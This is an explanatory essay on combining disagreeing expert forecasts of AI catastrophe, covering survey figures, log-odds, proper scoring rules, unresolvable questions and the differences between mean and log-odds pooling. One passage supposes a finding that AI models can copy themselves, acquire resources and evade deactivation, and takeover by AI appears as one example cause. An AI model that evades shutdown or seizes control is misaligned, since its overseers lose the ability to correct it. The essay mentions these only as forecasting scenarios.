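# Combining disagreeing forecasts of AI catastrophe when the outcome can never be scored

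## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and how forecasts are normally scored

Forecast aggregation means combining several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. Weather services do this routinely, and they can later check whether the combined forecast was more accurate than the separate ones by recording whether it rained. Forecasts of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence lack that check, because the outcome may never arrive in a form that lets anyone score the forecasters. Their estimates range from well under 1% to over 20%.

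Some methods pool the forecasts through some form of averaging, perhaps giving certain people more weight. Others are attempts to judge the forecasters without waiting for the outcome, using earlier events or other people's forecasts. Much of the justification for both kinds comes from ordinary forecasting, where questions resolve, meaning that they eventually get an agreed answer and someone can score the forecasts against it.

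### What the numbers refer to

Some of the most clearly specified recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, launched it in November 2025 with 339 experts. In the panel's ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked for the probability of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines such a catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is over 800 million people at today's population.

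The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability of this at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. It also gives the panel's medians for a catastrophe of that size from any cause, which were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

People who build AI systems often state much larger numbers, usually under the label p(doom) ("probability of doom"). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*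 (Axios, 2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hinton has also called such numbers wild guesses that reflect a gut feeling. More importantly for aggregation, it warns that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

The well-known 25% forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not refer to a clearly defined event. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei named no such event and gave no date. Two years earlier he had told Fortune (2023)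 that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that "this will go wrong". By June 2026, the summary of Emily Chang's interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), said he estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a specific event, civilizational collapse. The Forecasting Research Institute cites the 2025 Axios report for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which Amodei does not say there.

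Hubinger's figure was similarly altered within a week. Shendruk quotes "within the next decade" but a few lines later restates the forecast as one for 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

Expert surveys can differ just as much in what they count. In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and see some of the group's answers in between. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 18 of the 24 risks carried at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies continue as they are. The study's definition of catastrophe helps reconcile this with LEAP's 0.3% for the same year. Catastrophic harm included, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or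 intangible harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms.

A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of LEAP's threshold, and the costliest American hurricanes have each done more than $100 billion in damage. MIT FutureTech hosts the study's data, and the top level of its severity scale covers financial losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. The study also reports the experts' mean, which a few very high answers can pull upward, while LEAP reports the median. Retellings omit most of these details. The opening of Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives a one-in-five chance that AI acquires dangerous weapons capabilities or does harm on a scale that "could kill millions", without mentioning the dollar threshold.

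| Forecaster | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, median expert | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| LEAP, median expert | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi study, mean expert | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable intangible harm (18 separate risks) | 2030 | 10% or more for each |
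| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | within ten years | over 10% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | no date | 25% |

LEAP's second question shows how much a forecast depends on the definition of catastrophe. In the same weeks, the same panel gave a 62% chance to an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 2% chance to the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

Differences in definition cannot explain the whole gap. Hubinger's event is narrower than LEAP's and his horizon is shorter. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will almost certainly have killed more than 10% of people within some five-year period before 2050, so anyone who gives the first event more than 10% must give the second more than about 10% too. The median LEAP expert gives the second event 2%, so the two forecasts disagree by a factor of at least five even about the same event.

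### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The cleanest evidence of such disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. All participants answered the same questions about the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, along with dozens of shorter-run questions. The institute counts 80 of the 169 participants as experts and 89 as superforecasters, who are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or so. Neither the experts' knowledge of the subject nor the superforecasters' track record clearly shows which group is the better guide to the year 2100.

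The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters and updated their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other directly. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its reasoning. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments because the organizers wanted to find out whether either side could persuade the other.

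The median expert's final forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, again meaning the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years, was 20%. The median superforecaster's was 9%. For human extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. These totals cover all causes, though they are often cited as forecasts about AI. For AI alone, the medians among AI experts were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, compared with 2.13% and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups therefore differed by a factor of about two on catastrophe from any cause and nearly six on catastrophe from AI.

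The medians also don't show most of the spread. For AI extinction, the middle 90% of individual forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

LEAP's 5% forecast for 2100 falls between the forecasts of the two XPT groups. Some of the difference from the XPT experts' 12% may reflect four years of events, but much of it probably comes from whom the organizers invited to each panel.

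The tournament's most interesting result is that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion, and its meaning is open. People who weigh evidence as probability theory prescribes should move closer together as they exchange it. One explanation the organizers consider is that participants looked mainly for evidence on their own side, and had little reason not to, since nobody expects embarrassing feedback on a forecast for 2100. Participants also had dozens of questions to answer and may not have had time to go deeply into any one argument. Or each side may already have known most of what the other knew and still disagreed. Interpreting that last possibility requires the tools forecasters normally use to compare and score probabilities.

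### Odds and log-odds

In a later exercise by the same institute, in 2023, people skeptical of AI risk and people concerned about it debated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median forecast was 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% among the concerned group. The calculations from here on use these two medians.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p). The concerned group's 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. The skeptics' 0.12% gives 0.0012/0.9988, about 0.0012, or 1 to 832. Odds and probability are nearly equal when the probability is small, but the difference grows as the probability rises.

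Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The concerned group is at −1.39 and the skeptics are at −6.72, a difference of 5.34. The two groups are only about 20 percentage points apart in probability, but their log-odds are as far apart as those of 6.5% and 93.5%.

This scale is useful because evidence adds up on it. Suppose an observation is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from evidence, the observation multiplies anyone's odds by three, whatever their starting point, and so adds ln 3, about 1.1, to their log-odds. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. A participant who answers exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, which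 no amount of evidence can change.

### Calibration and scoring rules

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If she gives a 10% probability to each of 200 events, about 20 of them should happen if she is well calibrated at that level. If 60 happen, she is poorly calibrated there.

Calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose 10 out of 100 questions turn out "yes". One forecaster says 10% every time and is perfectly calibrated. Another says 40% on 20 of the questions, 8 of which turn out "yes", and 2.5% on the other 80, 2 of which turn out "yes". She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are far more informative because they show which questions are more likely to turn out "yes".

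A scoring rule measures both qualities in one number. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over those 100 questions, the first forecaster averages 0.09 and the second 0.0675, where lower is better.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Here is how the two groups would fare under each rule if the catastrophe question resolved:

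| | Skeptics (0.12%) | Concerned (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no catastrophe | 0.0000014 | 0.04 |
| Brier score, catastrophe | 0.998 | 0.64 |
| Log score, no catastrophe | −0.0012 | −0.22 |
| Log score, catastrophe | −6.73 | −1.61 |

The Brier and log scores treat rare events very differently. The Brier score can never exceed 1, so it barely distinguishes between forecasts that are close to zero. If a catastrophe happened, a person who had said 0.0012% would score 0.99998, almost the same as the 0.998 of the skeptics who had said 0.12%, although she had thought it a hundred times less likely. Her log score would be −11.3 and theirs −6.7. A forecaster who had said zero would get a log score of minus infinity, and no later forecasts could raise her average. The choice between the rules is mostly a matter of taste for everyday political questions, but it matters a great deal when the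 whole dispute is over small probabilities.

Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let q be her belief and p her report. With probability q the event happens and she scores (1−p)²; otherwise she scores p². Her expected score is

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q).

Her report affects only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% expects a score of 0.16 if she reports 20%, 0.17 if she reports 10%, and 0.20 if she reports zero.

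A rule that penalizes the distance between forecast and outcome, instead of its square, lacks this property. Under that rule, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.32 if she honestly reported 20% and only 0.20 if she reported zero, so she would do better by denying a risk she believes in. Anyone forecasting an unlikely event would have the same incentive to report zero. This is why properness matters so much in forecasting tournaments, and why anyone proposing a method for judging forecasters without an outcome has to show that honest forecasts still get the best expected score.

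A proper score on a single question is still weak evidence of who forecasts better. If 2100 comes without a catastrophe, the skeptics will have the better score, but the concerned group had given that outcome an 80% chance. The outcome is only 1.25 times as likely under the skeptics' forecast as under the concerned group's, so it favors the skeptics only slightly. This hardly matters in ordinary forecasting, because luck averages out over hundreds of resolved questions.

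### Different information and different assumptions

Two people can disagree because they have seen different evidence or because they interpret the same evidence with different assumptions.

Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns. In the "red" urn, two thirds of the balls are red and one third are white. In the "white" urn, the proportions are reversed. Ada and Ben both know the setup, so both start with a 50% probability that the coin chose the red urn, which is odds of 1. They may draw balls from the chosen urn, putting each one back. A red ball is twice as likely to come from the red urn as from the white urn, so it doubles the odds, and a white ball halves them.

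Ada draws three balls in private, all red. Her odds are now 8 and her probability 89%. Ben draws a red and two whites, which leaves him with odds of 1/2 and a probability of 33%. They are far apart, and information accounts for all of it. If they compare notes they will count four reds and two whites between them, reach odds of 4, and both say 80%. They need not even describe the balls. Since each knows where the other started, they can multiply 8 by 1/2 and get the same 4. An outsider with nothing but their two forecasts could do it for them, provided she knew that both had started at 50% and that they had drawn separate balls. (The simple average of their forecasts, 61%, would miss the answer.)

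Suppose Ada and Ben now watch the same six draws, four red and two white, but Ben does not believe the story about the coin. He thinks the urn came from a warehouse where one urn in a thousand is red. Ada says 80%. Ben multiplies his starting odds of 1 to 999 by 4 and says 0.4%. Because they have seen the same draws, averaging their forecasts no longer combines separate evidence. The average, 40%, is the forecast of someone who, after seeing the draws, finds the two stories about the urn's origin equally credible, and that view would need its own argument.

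More evidence would help in this case, if there were any. Each further ball would move Ada and Ben by the same amount in log-odds, so they would stay 6.9 apart, but their probabilities would still converge. Ten more red balls in a row would bring Ben to 80%, and Ada would by then be almost certain. More evidence may not help if they disagree about what a draw means. If Ben suspects that somebody arranged the top layer of balls, a long run of reds will raise Ada's probability but not his.

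The common prior assumption is that forecasters would agree if they had the same information. Ada and Ben satisfy it in the first story and violate it in the second. It is a strong assumption. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

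The XPT's participants did this for four months. They may still have shared a common prior, because people are not ideal reasoners and don't always absorb the arguments posted to their team page. But at least some of the gap seems to come from different priors, as with the warehouse and the coin. One forecaster may start from the record of past technologies, none of which has killed a tenth of humanity, and another from the prospect of machines more capable than people. After reading the same papers, the first can arrive at 0.12% and the second at 20%.

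## What it means for a question never to resolve

If questions like the one about 2100 resolved as reliably as questions about tomorrow's rain, we could eventually use scores to tell whether the skeptics or the concerned group forecast better, whatever caused them to disagree. But a question can fail to resolve for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four kinds of unresolvable question

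The simplest problem is delay. By 2101 anyone could check whether a catastrophe had happened, but most of the people who forecast it in the XPT will have died of old age. Policymakers can't wait that long either. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that a rigorous answer may take decades, and by then it may be too late to act on it.

Extinction creates a different problem because it leaves no one to score the forecast, pay the forecaster or receive the money. Lesser disasters can also disrupt scoring and payment. A catastrophe as LEAP defines it could leave most forecasters alive but destroy the institute that holds their forecasts and the banks that hold their prizes.

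A forecast can also depend on a condition that is never met. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. At most one of those conditions will come true, so nobody will ever observe the difference in risk between them, which a government deciding whether to slow AI down would want to know.

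When forecasts are conditional on whether a government adopts a policy, scoring only the one whose condition comes true mixes the policy's effect with the circumstances in which governments adopt it. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a carbon tax could look useless because politicians pass it only once Florida is under water. Karger and colleagues would rather ask what a policy would do if a government adopted it immediately, and they accept that such claims "can never be objectively resolved".

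*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that if a decision-maker always follows advice about which option to choose, and sees only the result of that option, the advice determines which forecasts anyone can check. An adviser who exaggerates an option's danger can therefore prevent it from being chosen and never be scored on the exaggeration. According to Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, markets for betting on the results of each option need a decision-maker who might choose any of them. But few governments would decide at random whether to release a dangerous AI system.

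Finally, people may not agree on what would count as a "yes". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares definitions of AI "loss of control" and finds that they vary too much to yield a clear, common definition. Some apply only to superintelligent systems, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires just a "sufficiently capable machine". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. Suppose that in 2040 AI systems run most companies and ministries with the approval of the people nominally in charge. Some observers would call this disempowerment and others automation, and more facts might not settle the disagreement.

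Organizers can remove the vagueness by defining catastrophe precisely, but the definition may be impractical to check and too narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the 22-person debate that produced the medians of 0.12% and 20%. The debate's organizers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, starting before 2100, in which, for at least a million years, annual world GDP stays below $1 trillion or the population stays below one million. Confirming a collapse would take a million years. The definition also leaves out a takeover in which AI systems run a growing economy and keep most people alive.

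A question's exact wording can also exclude smaller events. A LEAP survey included a question about when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

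### Lehmann's classification

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding people for information that nobody can check at once. He sorts the problems by who can observe the answer, and when:

- Only the respondent ever has access to the information. A participant in a drug trial reports her own side effects. Lehmann also puts long-term forecasts here, along with the effects of policies that nobody adopted.
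- The person asking will observe the answer later. This is ordinary forecasting, such as predicting next quarter's sales, and proper scoring rules work.
- The respondent observed the answer in the past and it is now gone, as with an eyewitness to a crime.
- Observing the answer would make the reward worthless. Lehmann's examples are the bankruptcy of the firm that pays the forecaster and a global catastrophe.

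Forecasts for 2100 loosely resemble the drug trial, since in both the forecaster has evidence about the answer but cannot observe it. Extinction clearly belongs with the bankruptcy. Vague questions fall outside the classification, because Lehmann leaves out cases in which there is no information to observe. Someone has to rewrite such a question before any payment scheme can work for it.

### Why payment after the event distorts the forecast

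Suppose a manager asks an analyst for the probability that their firm will go bankrupt this quarter, and promises to pay her for accuracy when the quarter ends. Lehmann argues that she should answer zero whatever she believes, because she will be paid for accuracy only if the firm survives.

This is an extreme case of a general formula. Let p now stand for the probability she believes and r for the one she reports. She receives her payment with probability a if the event happens and b if it does not. The payment is a fixed fee minus the Brier score. The fee does not depend on her report, so she should minimize the expected deduction:

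pa(1−r)² + (1−p)br².

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives her best report:

r = pa / (pa + (1−p)b).

This is the probability of the event given that she gets paid. The same formula holds for any proper scoring rule, because she should forecast as if she will be paid. Suppose she believes the event has a 10% chance of happening. If she is certain to be paid when it doesn't happen (b = 1) and has a 50% chance of being paid when it does (a = 0.5), she should report 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. This multiplies her true odds by a/b, so 1 to 9 becomes 1 to 18.

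With b = 1, her best reports are:

| Chance of payment if the event happens (a) | Believes 0.12% | Believes 10% | Believes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 5.3% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.0012% | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An outsider who sees a report of 0.25% can't tell whether it comes from a skeptic or from a worried forecaster who expects to be dead if the catastrophe happens. If she knew a and b, she could correct the distortion by multiplying the reported odds by b/a. When a = 0, she can't recover what each forecaster believes, because everyone gives the same answer.

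Prediction markets have the same problem. Anyone can buy "No" on human extinction without ever having to face a loss. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is a large part of why the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi do not offer such a market. The problem also distorts prices on related questions. In a version of the post's toy example, traders bet on whether a die will show 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 cancels all bets. A "Yes" contract that pays $1 is then worth 60 cents, although the probability of rolling 4, 5 or 6 is 50%. The formula gives the same 60%, with a = 1 and b = 2/3. For real markets that close within a year, however, the effect is usually too small to be worth betting on, according to the post.

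For disasters short of extinction, *a* may be above zero. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* notes that markets would probably, but not certainly, collapse after such an event. It also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's idea of trading tickets to refuges, which keep their value in a disaster much better than money does.

A small chance of being scored does not by itself discourage honest forecasts. Lehmann gives the example of asking for forecasts about ten studies when researchers will repeat perhaps one of them. If the chance of a check is 1% whatever the answer, then a = b = 0.01, the two cancel in the formula, and a forecaster still maximizes her expected reward by reporting honestly. Delay has much the same effect, as long as she is equally unlikely to collect her prize in 2100 whether or not the catastrophe happens. But a 1% chance of being scored cuts her expected reward to a hundredth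 of what it would be if scoring were certain, and she may no longer think the question worth studying. A larger prize cannot correct the effect of extinction, which makes a much smaller than b.

Judging forecasters only after disasters distorts their reports in the opposite direction, because b is then close to zero and the best report is close to 100%. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster whose predictions were deliberately far too high. Her mean squared error over all cases was 6.96, against 0.67 for the best possible forecast. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, her error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. If enough people survive a disaster to praise those who warned of it, their praise therefore rewards exaggeration.

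The formula shows only that payment after the event gives people no reason to answer honestly. Many people answer honestly without any reward. None of this shows that published forecasts of AI catastrophe are too low or too high.

### How little survival teaches

An uneventful century would favor the skeptics only slightly, and a few uneventful years would favor them even less. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.3%, the LEAP median. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the odds favoring the second forecaster grow by a factor of only 0.997/0.90, or about 1.11. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two would then have 53% confidence in the second and 47% in the first.

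If both forecasters repeated their forecasts each period, it would take 23 periods without a catastrophe, roughly a century, to bring those odds to 10 to 1. A single catastrophe would multiply the odds in favor of the first forecaster by 33, but there might be no survivors to use that result.

Survival to 2030 is also no evidence about dangers that both forecasters place after 2030. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) work out how to score forecasts of when an event, such as a flood or strong wind, will happen if it has not happened by the cut-off. Their methods compare only the part of each forecast that lies before the cut-off, so two people whose median dates for a catastrophe are 2060 and 2090 would tie in 2030 if judged on those medians. Forecasts of the mean date have no sound score of this kind, because the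 mean depends on the years after the cut-off.

For extinction, even the factor of 1.11 is open to dispute, because nobody would survive to observe the alternative. In 2010, astronomers and philosophers including Nick Bostrom argued that this can make the historical record look more reassuring than it should, though others reject this reasoning entirely.

### Four senses of validity

Without outcomes, it is easy to call a method valid in one sense and then rely on it in another. Four senses matter here.

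A method has *incentive validity* if people expect the best reward for working on the question and reporting what they believe. A flat fee removes the reason to lie, but also any financial reason to do the work. Scoring against the outcome has incentive validity for forecasts of tomorrow's rain but not for forecasts of extinction.

A method has *model validity* if it combines information correctly under a stated model of what the forecasters know. Multiplying Ada's and Ben's odds was right because their draws were separate, and would have been wrong if they had shared draws. Checking the mathematics does not require an outcome, but someone still has to argue that the model fits the forecasters.

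A method has *transfer validity* if its good record on resolved questions carries over to the unresolvable one. To say that a method has it is to make an empirical claim that the two kinds of question are similar, which is hard to test when one kind never resolves. Karger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one yet knew how fast the link between short-run and long-run accuracy fades.

A method has *decision validity* if its result is useful for the decision at hand. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 1%, pooled forecasts of 5% and 15% lead to the same decision, but the difference may matter a lot when deciding how much to spend.

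### Tests that need no outcome

One test that forecasters can fail today is coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten checks. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and extinction cannot be more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. An overall forecast must also equal the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each condition is.

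LEAP's medians can illustrate that last check. Suppose AI progress by 2030 will be either slow or rapid. For a catastrophe by 2050, the experts' medians were 1% under slow progress, 5% under rapid progress and 2% overall, which implies a 25% chance of rapid progress. For 2100 they were 2%, 10% and 5%, which implies 37.5%. Both chances refer to the same progress by 2030, so one person who gave all six answers would be contradicting herself. The panel's medians can differ this way without anyone making an error, because real progress could fall between the two scenarios, and medians across many people can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. But when applied to one person's answers, the check can reveal an error in a forecast for 2100 before that year arrives.

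*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at a forecaster's stated probabilities. One AI model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, a 38.3% chance that it would fall in the neighboring range, and an 81.7% chance that it would fall in either. Anyone who bought the first two bets and sold the third would make money whatever the stock did. Across 15 models, the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

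The link between coherence and accuracy is of limited help in judging forecasts of AI catastrophe. Paleka and colleagues also found that coherence went with accuracy, but when they built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies, its accuracy did not improve. Coherence seems to be more a sign of a good forecaster than a cause of good forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar note that a person who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A skeptic who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.12% and a concerned forecaster who puts it at 20% can both be coherent too.

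*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) addresses how to test estimates that nobody can check directly. It replaces the experts in a Delphi study with language models that play different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence officer, and give reasons for their estimates. The paper requires any reliable estimator to be accurate and calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and to change its estimates in the right direction when given relevant evidence. It treats agreement with human experts and sound reasoning only as supporting evidence, since experts can be wrong.

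For the known answers, they used the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. The two strongest models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, gave estimates that correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were typically off by about five percentage points. To test how the panel responded to evidence, they withheld the names of the agents and the tasks. On two of the three sets the correlation then fell below zero, and restoring the agents' names recovered most of the loss.

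The panels did worse on forecasts that are hardest to check. Using two models, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study in which 22 experts had forecast how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, as far ahead as 2300. For 2050 under high warming, the models' medians were about half the experts' median. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can give final proof.

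The tests also work poorly for small probabilities. An average error of five percentage points is good when success rates run from 0 to 100%, but it is larger than the difference between 0.12% and LEAP's 5%. Responding to evidence also doesn't show that a forecaster's starting probability was right. If a worrying experiment moves a skeptic from 0.12% to 0.2% and a concerned forecaster from 20% to 30%, both pass the test, but like Ada and Ben, they remain about as far apart in log-odds as before.

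## Averaging: the mean, the median and log-odds pooling

Each group's forecast is coherent, so a government that wants to combine the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% into one number has to choose a formula. The two most common are the mean, which gives about 10%, and log-odds pooling, which gives about 1.7%.

### Three formulas

The linear pool is the ordinary mean of the probabilities, with or without weights. If the forecasts are p₁, …, pₙ and the weights w₁, …, wₙ add up to 1, the pooled forecast is

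p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ.

With equal weights, the two groups' mean is 10.06%.

The log-odds pool averages log-odds instead of probabilities:

ln(p/(1−p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ)).

The groups' log-odds are −6.72 and −1.39, and their average is about −4.06, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.7%. Multiplying the two groups' odds and taking the square root gives the same answer, which is why many forecasters call this pool the geometric mean of odds.

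The median is the middle forecast. With only two forecasts, it is usually taken as their midpoint, again 10.06%, so it can differ from the mean only on larger panels. Suppose 11 skeptics all say 0.12% and 10 concerned forecasters all say 20%. The median is 0.12%. If one skeptic switches to 20%, the median jumps to 20%, while the mean rises from 9.6% to 10.5% and the log-odds pool from 1.5% to 1.9%. The median limits the influence of a few extreme forecasts, but on a panel with two camps it mostly shows which camp is larger, and that depends on whom the organizers invited.

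The choice of formula matters less for moderate probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of a meteorologist whose three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35%, the log-odds pool is 31% and the median is 25%.

The formulas respond very differently to forecasts near zero. If the skeptics lowered their forecast a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the mean would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%, but the log-odds pool would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. The mean of two forecasts can never be less than half the higher one.

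### Pooling before or after new evidence

One theoretical argument for the log-odds pool concerns new evidence. Suppose both groups learn of evidence that they agree is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. It seems that it should not matter whether they revise their forecasts and then pool them, or pool first and then revise the result.

The log-odds pool gives the same result whether forecasters revise their forecasts before or after pooling. If new evidence tripled everyone's odds, the skeptics would go from 0.12% to 0.36% and the concerned group from 20% to 42.9%, and pooling those gives 4.9%. Tripling the odds of the original pooled forecast of 1.7% also gives 4.9%. With the mean, revising first gives 21.6% and pooling first gives 25.1%. Statisticians call the log-odds pool's property external Bayesianity, because an outsider can treat the whole group as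 one person who follows Bayes' rule.

With the mean, the order of pooling and updating matters only if the groups' weights stay fixed. Suppose the observation had a 60% chance of occurring if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. Before seeing it, the concerned group would have given it a 28% chance and the skeptics a 20% chance. Anyone who started out trusting the two groups equally should now give the concerned group 58% of the weight, because it gave the observation a higher probability. With these new weights, the mean of the revised forecasts is 25.1%, the same as pooling the forecasts first and then updating.

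The argument also assumes that the forecasters agree on how strong the evidence is, which is doubtful for AI catastrophe. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described how participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person debate thought they would respond if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The skeptics, who considered this finding very unlikely by 2030, would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, multiplying their odds by about ten.

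If the concerned group also multiplied its odds by ten, its forecast would rise from 20% to 71%. But its current 20% has to equal the probability-weighted average of what it would believe after each possible finding, so it could move that far only if it gave this finding at most a 28% chance. A group that already expects AI to gain these abilities therefore can't multiply its odds by ten when they arrive.

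External Bayesianity would not justify the 1.7% even if everyone agreed about the evidence, because the log-odds pool has this property with any weights that add up to 1. Giving the skeptics 90% of the weight produces a pooled forecast of 0.2%, while giving the concerned group 90% produces 12.8%.

### Splitting the catastrophe by cause

The main theoretical argument for the mean is that the pooled risk does not depend on how anyone divides the catastrophe into smaller events, a property known as marginalization. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The log-odds pool gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. The mean gives each event a third, which adds up to 100%.

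The problem can be much larger for small probabilities. Suppose the skeptics' 0.12% consists of 0.11% for deliberate misuse of AI and 0.01% for a takeover by AI systems, while the concerned group's 20% consists of 1% for misuse and 19% for takeover:

| | Misuse | Takeover | Sum | Pooled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.56% | 9.51% | 10.06% | 10.06% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.33% | 0.48% | 0.81% | 1.70% |

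Asking about each cause separately halves the log-odds pool, even though no forecaster has changed their mind. An organizer who wanted a low number could get one by asking about more causes.

A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested rescaling the pooled probabilities to add up to 1. This would fix the three-event example but not the AI one. Pooling misuse, takeover and no catastrophe and then rescaling gives a total risk of 0.85%, still only half of 1.7%. Rescaling would also make the pooled probability of an event depend on which other questions the organizers had asked, as the post's author replied.

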